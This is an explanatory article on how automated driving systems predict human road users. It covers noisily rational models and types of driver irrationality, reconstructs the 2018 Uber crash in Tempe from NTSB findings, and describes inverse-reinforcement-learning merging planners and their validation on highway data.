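# What autonomous driving learned about predicting irrational human road users

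## How a self-driving car forecasts people, and what counts as irrational

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human at the controls. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver by the time of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A car's sensors can measure where a cyclist is and how fast she is moving, but not that she is late for work or hasn't noticed the car. The system therefore has to forecast what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do over the next few seconds, and most forecasting methods rely on some assumption about how sensibly people behave.

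A self-driving car's assumptions about how people will behave are hard to get right. Drivers misjudge gaps, cyclists ride through red lights, and pedestrians step off the kerb while looking at a phone. Engineers first borrowed descriptions of such behaviour from economics and psychology, where researchers have spent decades recording how people fall short of ideal decision-making. More recently they have turned to large models trained on recorded traffic, which tend to fail in different situations from the earlier approach.

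### From sensors to a decision

In a safety report, Waymo (2020) reduced driving to four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. To find its position, the car compares its sensor readings with a detailed three-dimensional map. Perception software then turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading. Prediction software uses that list to work out several paths each moving object might follow. The planner uses those predictions to choose the car's own trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over time. Finally, the control stage converts the trajectory into steering and braking.

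Engineers have built driverless vehicles from separate modules of this kind since the 2004 Grand Challenge, a robot-car race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction as a function that takes what the system observed over the last few seconds and returns a probability distribution over what happens in the next few. On Waymo's public dataset, a standard test for such software, the predictor is given one second of history and must forecast eight seconds ahead, with six candidate futures. Two other common tests, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, require forecasts of six seconds. The predictor needs several candidates because a driver nearing a junction may turn or go straight on, and averaging those two paths would produce one that nobody drives.

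A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so the planner often has to commit before other people have shown what they will do. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example. An automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the light has just turned yellow for a human driver approaching from the other side. The car can turn if the driver stops, but turning will cause a collision if the driver races the light.

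A wrong forecast can therefore lead to a collision or to needless stopping, where the car waits at a clear junction or brakes hard for someone who was never going to step out. Waymo describes the same trade-off at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona, where turning left too early endangers oncoming traffic and turning too late frustrates the drivers behind.

Suppose a collision counts as a thousand times worse than a needless wait, and let p be the probability that the oncoming driver races the light. Turning then has an average penalty of 1000 × p, and waiting has an average penalty of 1 − p, so turning is better only when p is below about one in a thousand. The car should wait whether the forecast is 1% or 30%, but turn if it is 0.01%. The predictor therefore has to be accurate about unlikely behaviour, which has the fewest recorded examples. An engineer can lower the threshold to reduce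 collisions or raise it to reduce needless waits, but reducing both requires a better forecast.

Errors early in the chain affect later steps. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists can look alike to a sensor, as Waymo points out, but pedestrians move more slowly and change direction more suddenly, so a wrong label leads to a wrong forecast. Most public tests don't expose this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, the predictor in these tests receives clean, curated tracks of past movement, and its output is scored against a recording with no planner attached, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the car drives better.

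The stages have also become less separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses the sensor data for fast reactions and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that forecasts other road users and also generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo says a separate validation layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further and train a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure systems of that type did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its rivals dispute it. But it seems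 clear that a forecast made inside a single network is harder to inspect when it goes wrong.

### Two ways to make the forecast

The simplest predictors assume a person will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. This works tolerably for about a second on an open road, but it can't predict a turn. Longer forecasts need either some explanation of why people move as they do or a lot of data.

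Inverse planning treats the other driver as someone planning towards a goal. It represents what that driver wants as a reward, a number for how good an outcome is for them. Engineers estimate the reward from recorded driving, then compute what a person with that reward would do next. The predictor in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* (Hu, Sun and Tomizuka, 2019) calculates the reward from the distance between the two vehicles, the gap between a car's speed and the speed limit, its acceleration, and its drift from the target lane. Because drivers want much the same things from one place to another, the method copes fairly well with roads that are absent from the data. But it assumes that drivers are roughly rational, and Hu and colleagues warn that forecasts made this way can miss the dangerous behaviour a car most needs to foresee.

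A learned predictor does not use the theory. Engineers train it on recorded traffic, and it outputs likely trajectories without using explicit goals or rewards. This approach now dominates the public benchmarks. It can reproduce foolish driving as readily as sensible driving if the data include it, but often they don't. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings of everyday traffic contain mostly typical behaviour and tend to leave out crashes and near misses. Conversely, if the recordings of a junction happen to contain mostly reckless drivers, a model trained on them will forecast too much recklessness there.

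Learned models and planning models can be combined. Hu and colleagues used a learned model to propose trajectories for another car at a roundabout, then used a planning model to reweight the proposals by how well each would serve that car's driver.

### The noisily rational model

No one who builds an inverse-planning predictor supposes that people always pick the best option. The usual concession is the noisily rational model, in which a person picks better options more often, with random error. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(θ × reward). Written out in full, for an action a with reward R(a):

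P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / Σ exp(θ × R(a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient θ sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best option. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) traces the idea to 1959 work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and calls it the most common way to model people as departing randomly from the optimum. Computer scientists often call it "Boltzmann rationality", while Sarkar and Czarnecki use the economists' term, "quantal response".

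If two actions have rewards 1 and 0 and θ = 2, the person chooses the better one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. With θ = 0, both exponentials equal 1, so the person chooses at random, with probability 50% for each action. As θ grows, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1. Only the difference in reward matters, so the model makes mistakes common when they lose little reward and rare when they lose a lot. This is a reasonable first description of how people choose between two almost equally good gaps in traffic.

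In the left-turn example, stopping at the yellow light might be worth 1 to the oncoming driver and racing through it 0. At θ = 2, the model gives a 12% chance of racing. That is far above the 0.1% threshold, so the automated car waits at every yellow light where a driver is approaching. If only θ changes, to 7, the same driver's chance of racing falls to 0.09% and the car turns.

But when θ is zero or more, the formula can never make the worse of two actions the more likely one. If seven in ten drivers race this light even though racing is the worse choice, the closest the formula can get is five in ten, at θ = 0, where it ignores the rewards.

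### Five things that get called irrational

Whether that limit matters depends on what has gone wrong, and "irrational" covers at least five different situations on the road.

**Random errors** fall on both sides of the intended action and average out. For example, a driver who means to stop at the line may overshoot by half a metre one day and stop short the next. The noisily rational model is roughly right for these errors, and the remedy is to measure their spread and leave room for it.

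Some errors are **systematic biases**, which lean the same way every time. In Kwon and colleagues' example, the oncoming driver has a 95% chance of making the light. Stopping is still the better choice on average, because making the light saves only a little time and missing it may lead to a fine or a crash, but a risk-seeking driver goes anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of traffic models, lists other tendencies: drivers give too much weight to rare catastrophes, feel losses more than gains, and settle for an option that is good enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that noise cannot explain all the ways in which people fall short of the best choice.

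The remedy is to change how the modelled person weighs outcomes rather than to add more noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with one specific flaw at a time, such as optimism, loss aversion or an exaggerated sense of control, and then tried to infer each person's reward from their actions. Treating a biased person as noisy could give worse results than making no inference. A model with the right type of bias did better than the noisy model, even when the bias's strength was slightly off. However, the experimenters knew each simulated person's true flaw, which nobody knows about a stranger in traffic.

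**Limited attention or foresight.** A person can plan well and still fail to account for something on the road. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world where a driver heads for a goal past parked cars and two patches of ice. Each move on ice has a 40% chance of sliding the car sideways. A driver who attends to everything steers round both patches. One with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch, and one with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. An observer who assumes full attention could easily conclude that this last driver does not mind crashing. It is likelier that the driver overlooks ice because they learned to drive somewhere it is rare, such as southern California.

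The remedy is to estimate what the person has noticed. Banerjee and colleagues did this for 1,000 simulated drivers, using only the path each one took. The method detected a habit of ignoring traffic cones better than a habit of ignoring parked cars, because parked cars matter so much to the plan that the simulated drivers tended to attend to them anyway. This is a problem for safety, since the lapses with the worst consequences were harder to detect. Similarly, a model can account for short foresight by using a shorter planning horizon. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right for an immediate gain, which a far-sighted driver does not do however much he likes speed.

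Some drivers break rules because doing so serves their own aims. A driver about to miss an exit may cut across through far too small a gap, having seen the other car and judged the distance correctly, because he cares more about making the exit than keeping a safe margin. An engineer who treats this as random error will miss the fault in the modelled reward, which assumes that everyone values safe distance and obeying the law as much as the rulebook requires. Sarkar and Czarnecki instead give each driver separate rationality coefficients for distance, time to collision and progress, and allow them to be negative. They can then model an aggressive cut-in as a driver with negative coefficients for the two safety aims and a positive one for progress. Few models went this far in the period covered by Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020). *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling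 and Predicting Human Driver* reviews 200 models of driver behaviour and reports that models estimating whether a driver intends to obey a traffic signal are uncommon.

**Behaviour that only looks odd because the predictor's model is wrong.** Waymo (2019) describes a vehicle that predicted a cyclist would swing out of the bike lane into the path of cars, because it had detected a trailer parked in the lane ahead. With a model that left out the trailer, the cyclist's sensible move would seem to have no reason. Engineers call a model misspecified when its assumptions exclude the way a person really behaves, and the remedy is to add the missing obstacle or goal. Lowering θ would make the swerve less surprising under the model but wouldn't correct the model's assumptions.

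The car has no labels telling it why someone is moving sideways. A wobble, a gamble, a missed glance and a detour round a trailer can all begin with the same half-metre of movement, and the planner may have to respond before the next half-metre shows which it is. Brown and colleagues describe one partial solution, anomaly detection, in which software flags behaviour that departs from the forecast and makes the car more cautious. The software doesn't need to identify why the person acted that way, but every false alarm causes a needless stop.

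## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian given no goal

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The SUV's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

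The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the prediction software in unusual detail, so this is one of the few fatal crashes where an outsider can follow the software's predictions step by step.

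### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling north at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from the left, so she had to pass the left-turn lanes and the left through lane before she reached the SUV's lane. The table condenses one from the NTSB, and "static" means the software predicted no movement.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
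|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static | Continued at about 45 mph |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No change |
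| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Detected an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

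The SUV lost a little speed before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

For almost four seconds the software alternated between predicting that Herzberg would stay where she was and predicting that she would travel up the road in the lane beside the SUV. Both forecasts kept her out of the SUV's way, so neither triggered braking. When she was partly in the SUV's lane, the planner planned to pass her on the right. This would have been sensible if she had been stationary, but she was walking from left to right, into the space the SUV was about to use, and within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

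The pedestrian entered the left through lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the SUV's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she was moving at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. If the software had known her speed and direction, even a straight-line forecast at constant speed would have put her in front of the SUV.

### How a label became a forecast

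Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then generated several possible trajectories for the object from the typical goal of its class and from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it). The software generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane with the traffic, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

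This method resembles inverse planning but is cruder. The software looked up a likely goal from a road user's class and position on the map instead of inferring one from how they moved. That works well for most cars in most lanes, but it made the forecast depend heavily on the class, and the software kept reclassifying Herzberg.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Without earlier positions, it could not calculate her speed, so it in effect treated her as a new object and usually forecast that she would stay still. If the label lasted a little longer, the software combined a fraction of a second of history with the goal of following the lane, and forecast that she would travel up the road.

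The "other" class made this worse. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it assumed the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. This rule made the car less cautious around objects it could not identify, when it needed to be more cautious.

Uber's software could, however, predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. If it continually detected someone and classified them as a pedestrian, it could project a crossing path from their observed velocity, even without a goal. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it never made this projection for her or directly applied the rule that left pedestrians without a goal away from crosswalks. It forecast her path wrongly because it assigned her the goals of a vehicle and a bicycle.

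### One second without braking

By the time the software recognised the danger, a second set of rules governed what the car could do. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. When the system detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real.

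Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. A test car that often detects hazards that don't exist will brake violently on an open road, and the driver behind may not stop in time. This is the same trade-off between collisions and needless stops, but Uber made it in the braking stage, after the forecast. The company accepted a slower response to real emergencies in return for fewer needless stops, and relied on the human operator to intervene during the delay.

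If the danger remained after one second, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. In Herzberg's case, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* stated that the system alerted the operator when the suppression began, but the NTSB found that the alert came when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

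These limits also determined how early the forecast had to be right. At 44 mph, a car that increases its braking at 5 m/s³ up to 7 m/s² needs about 40 metres to stop, the distance it covers in two seconds at its original speed. So to stop short of Herzberg within its normal limits, the SUV had to start braking about two seconds before impact. At that point the software was still forecasting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

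Even late braking could have made the crash less severe. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Braking at 7 m/s² under that limit, from the moment the software detected the emergency, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a policy of not braking solely to reduce the severity of a collision, and for removing other protection.

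The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them, partly because slowing the SUV gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true figure might be lower. Even so, Volvo's system, which was already on sale, would probably have done better than Uber's experimental one.

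### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, not the prediction software. She had been distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final long glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted for five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

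The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Toxicology tests had found a high level of methamphetamine, but the NTSB could not establish whether she failed to see the SUV, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her.

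In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green objected to this ranking. He argued that 72 uneventful trips round the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so it made little sense to call the operator the cause and Uber only a contributor. The NTSB's evidence partly supports him, since it cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automation. But the operator chose to put on a television show, which broke a company rule she had been taught. Both accounts include her distraction and the conditions that made it likely, so the dispute is mostly about how to rank the causes.

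Uber's safety plan therefore depended on predicting the behavior of its own operators as well as that of other road users. The company assumed that an operator would stay alert, notice a hazard and react within the second that action suppression allowed. It could have checked this assumption against video of its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car in the autumn of 2017. In the crash, the system delayed braking to give the operator time to act, but the operator was looking at a phone.

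### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Two people now sat in each car. Uber also moved its own radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber also rewrote the rules that had failed in Tempe. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. That is encouraging, but Uber had tested the change only up to 25 mph, and a false alarm is more dangerous at 45 mph.

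At the NTSB's request, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In this simulation, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

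Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the investigation, also records that the new software included changes beyond those Uber had described. The simulation shows that the changes together would have worked in this case, but not how much each contributed. The new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from the start, so we can learn little from the test about what would have happened if her label had kept changing.

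### Did the system assume that people obey the law?

Many news reports gave a simpler explanation. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document according to which the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". On this reading, Herzberg died because she was jaywalking and Uber had designed the car on the assumption that everyone would obey the law.

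The claim that the software couldn't recognise pedestrians outside crosswalks is probably too strong. In its final report, the NTSB wrote that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The software also had a rule for projecting a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, which would have been pointless if it could never recognise pedestrians there. The report isn't entirely consistent, since the NTSB earlier attributes the failure to classify Herzberg to the lack of a crosswalk. But the detailed description of the software fits the statement about jaywalking better.

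There is more truth in the broader criticism. Uber's software had no goal that matched what Herzberg was doing. It did not forecast that she would wait for the SUV to pass, as Arizona law required, the way a system might if it expected people to follow a rule until they visibly broke it. Its goals came from orderly traffic, where vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes and pedestrians cross at crosswalks, so its forecasts leaned toward lawful behavior without anyone needing to write "people obey the law" into the code.

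Rarity can't explain why Uber overlooked jaywalking. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the final report that more than 70% of American pedestrian deaths happen between intersections. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalkers, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Its software, however, had no matching goal to assign to pedestrians. Jason Levine, then head of a consumer group, complained in the Center for Auto Safety's *Uber’s self-driving cars had a major flaw* that such programming "chooses to ignore the realities of how people interact with public infrastructure".

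If Uber had only added a midblock crossing goal for pedestrians, the forecasts in the table would have been the same. The software would have assigned the goal to objects it classified as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

If Uber had changed nothing except to keep the tracking history, the software would have had a record of the pedestrian's steady sideways movement from the first seconds. That record was probably the most useful single thing it lacked. But the software would still have predicted that she would stay in place whenever it labeled her "other", and the lane-following goal would still have shifted its forecast toward travel along the lane whenever it labeled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle". At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had 0.3 seconds of history for a "vehicle" and still predicted that it would follow the lane. A longer history might have outweighed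 the goal, but the published data don't show whether it would have.

A better model of cyclists could also have helped. People cross roads on bicycles or walking beside them, and a predictor that gave this some probability might have raised a warning when the "bicycle" label appeared, about 2.5 seconds before impact. The SUV would then have had roughly half a second before it needed to start braking to stop within its limits. For a comfortable margin, the software also needed to remember where the pedestrian had been.

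Adding random error to the forecasts, as the noisily rational model does, would have been a poor substitute for either repair. Herzberg may have misjudged the danger, but she was walking steadily to the other side of the road, and the software kept losing the evidence of that.

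## The merging experiments: treating drivers as planners with a reward to infer

An inverse-planning system infers people's goals from how they drive, whereas Uber's software looked them up. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner on this idea in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) and tried it on volunteers in a driving simulator. Their modelled driver also reacts to the automated car, so the planner can choose a manoeuvre for the reaction it will cause, such as pulling into a gap because the driver behind will brake.

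### Why a cautious car gets stuck

Planners have traditionally forecast where other people would go and then kept out of their way. This works in light traffic, but in a crowd the surroundings can become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

The same can happen to a car merging onto a busy motorway. Suppose the cars in the next lane travel at 25 metres per second with 30 metres between them. The merging car is 5 metres long and needs one second of clear road, or 25 metres, both in front and behind, so it needs a gap of 55 metres. If the planner assumes that nobody will react, no gap is long enough, and the car stops at the end of the slip road. But if the driver behind slows by 3 metres per second, the gap grows to 55 metres in a little over eight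 seconds.

Uncertainty makes freezing worse, because cautious forecasts of several people's paths can together cover all the free space. Better forecasts help, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a robot with no model of cooperation can freeze even when it knows everyone's path exactly. In the motorway example, the forecast that every driver will hold 25 metres per second may be perfectly accurate as long as nobody tries to merge.

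Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested models of cooperation over 488 runs of a robot through real crowds. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, concluded that modelling cooperation is critical for moving through dense crowds safely and efficiently. Milder versions of the problem appear before a robot stops altogether. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of an automated car creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

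### Fitting a reward to recorded driving

To predict whether another driver will give way, the planner needs an estimate of what that driver gains and loses by doing so. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such a reward from behaviour. A version widely used for driving follows the principle of maximum entropy, so it matches the recorded driving on average and assumes as little as possible beyond that.

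An engineer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe a stretch of driving. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis that covers the 2016 work in detail, used five: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. The reward of a trajectory ζ is a weighted sum of its features:

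R(ζ) = w₁f₁(ζ) + w₂f₂(ζ) + … + w_K f_K(ζ)

A driver who hates being close to other cars has a large negative weight on closeness. The method applies the noisily rational formula to whole trajectories instead of single actions, so a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The sum in the formula runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken from the same starting point. The weights absorb the rationality coefficient θ, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling θ. Recorded driving alone therefore can't distinguish a reliable driver with mild preferences from an erratic driver with strong ones.

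Finally, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For each feature, it compares the average in the human driving with the average the model predicts under the current weights. If closeness averages 0.2 in the human driving and the model predicts 0.5, the computer lowers the weight on closeness, which makes close passes less likely, and compares again. It stops when the averages match.

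The sum is hard to compute because a driver could follow infinitely many trajectories. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) approximates the reward near each recorded trajectory with a simpler function that can be summed exactly. This assumes that small changes to the recorded driving would not have improved it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) instead assumes that a driver considers a limited set of options. Its software generates five-second paths that keep the lane or move one lane left or right, and that raise or lower the car's speed by up to 7 metres per second.

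Huang and colleagues used recordings of US Highway 101 from NGSIM, a public dataset. They fitted an individual reward to each of 100 drivers and one shared reward to a group of drivers. They measured error as the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most likely forecasts. In clips held back for testing, the error averaged 1.8 metres with individual rewards and 2.3 metres with the shared one.

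The true advantage of individual rewards is probably smaller. The experimenters cut 50 five-second clips from about a minute of each person's driving, so the clips must overlap, and the fitting and test data probably shared some of the same driving. In any case, a car that meets a stranger must at first rely on something like the shared reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle irrational decisions.

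### Choosing an action by its effect on the driver

The 2016 planner puts one optimisation inside another. Let x be the current situation, u_C the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next moments, and u_D the driver's. For any plan the car might follow, the inner step finds the driver's best response:

u_D*(x, u_C) = the u_D that maximises R_D(x, u_C, u_D)

The outer step finds the plan that works out best for the car once the driver has responded:

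u_C* = the u_C that maximises R_C(x, u_C, u_D*(x, u_C))

For example, suppose a car can either merge ahead of a driver or wait. If it merges, the driver gets −2 for braking and −100 for holding speed, which causes a collision, so the driver's best response is to brake. The car gets 5 for merging if the driver brakes and 1 for waiting, so it merges. A planner that treated the driver as a moving obstacle would expect a collision and wait. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast, with one car merging behind the human driver and the other merging ahead.

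Steering and braking vary continuously, so the planner can't simply compare two options. It needs to know how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan shifts slightly. At the best response, the slope of the driver's reward with respect to the driver's own action is zero, since otherwise a small change would improve it. The slope has to stay at zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives:

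∂u_D*/∂u_C = −[∂²R_D/∂u_D²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_D/∂u_D∂u_C

The term in brackets measures how sharply the driver's reward drops on either side of the best action. The last term measures how much the car's plan changes what the driver would gain by acting differently. A driver with strong preferences about speed will therefore adjust less to the same manoeuvre. With this slope, the planner can improve its plan step by step in near real time.

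Sadigh considered a full two-player game, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. Such games take too long to solve, and people don't solve them in everyday tasks. The planner uses a leader-follower version instead. It assumes the driver correctly anticipates the car's next moves, responds to them without trying to influence the car, and has the same reward as every other driver. The car carries out only the first step of its plan before computing a new one, so it can correct a bad forecast if there is still time.

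Sadigh fit the weights with the noisily rational formula, which models drivers' choices as partly random. The planner then drops this randomness and assigns all probability to the driver's single best response.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh fitted the reward to one person's driving in a simulator, then recruited ten other people with at least two years' driving experience to drive alongside the automated car. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the control condition, Sadigh rewarded the car for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental condition, Sadigh also rewarded it for having a particular effect on the human driver.

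| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | Result with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged ahead of the driver | Lower squared speed than in the control condition, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third free | Further left (p < 0.0001) or further right (p < 0.001), as planned |
| Driver crosses the intersection first | Backed up slightly at a four-way stop | More drivers went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

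The car's reversing manoeuvre came out of the optimisation, and nobody had programmed it as a signal. Presumably, backing up lowers the modelled driver's penalty for being close to the car, which makes going first the driver's best response. People also took it as a cue to go first, although the reward used to model them had been inferred from someone else's driving.

The statistics are strong evidence that the car could push drivers in the direction it had planned. But they describe average behaviour, and Sadigh notes that the real drivers did not exactly match the model's ideal driver. An average effect may be enough for steering traffic, but the important drivers for safety are the few who don't brake, and a study of ten people who couldn't get hurt provides little evidence about them.

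### Testing the driver model on real traffic

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, argued that researchers should check a driver model against real traffic before a planner relies on it. They compared top-down simulators to video games, which lack the motion and sense of risk of real driving. They rebuilt the Berkeley driver model from its published equations and code, and tested it on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

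Siebinga and colleagues selected 5,581 lane changes to the left. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward has no term for that rule. They tried to fit a separate set of reward weights to each lane change, but the fitting failed in 2,302 cases. They then put each of the remaining 3,279 modelled drivers back into the situation its weights came from, with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go.

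Their test has two stages. The first checks tactical behaviour, meaning which manoeuvre the modelled driver makes. If people really make that manoeuvre, the second stage checks operational behaviour, meaning how the driver carries it out, including the safety margins. Checking the manoeuvre first matters because a single error score can be low even when the forecast includes a crash. A forecast path may run close to the real one and still pass through a car in the next lane.

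Every human driver in the sample had changed lanes without a collision. The modelled drivers changed lanes in only 40.2% of cases. They hit another vehicle in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0%, and stayed in lane in the other 18.1%.

Even the modelled drivers who did change lanes did so much later than people do. Siebinga and colleagues measured the inverse of time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their present speed). At the moment of changing lanes, this inverse averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, corresponding to roughly five seconds and two seconds. The modelled drivers who stayed in lane mostly tailgated, whereas people let the gap drift around a distance they prefer.

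Many of the collisions had the same cause. The model penalises closeness within an area of fixed size around each vehicle, and fitting can change only the weight of that penalty. Real drivers often moved left into that area to overtake because they could see that the gap was safe. The model could be fitted to this behaviour only by making the weight very low, as if the driver hardly minded a collision. In the same traffic, moving left still carried a small penalty for the modelled driver, so it stayed in lane and ran into the vehicle ahead.

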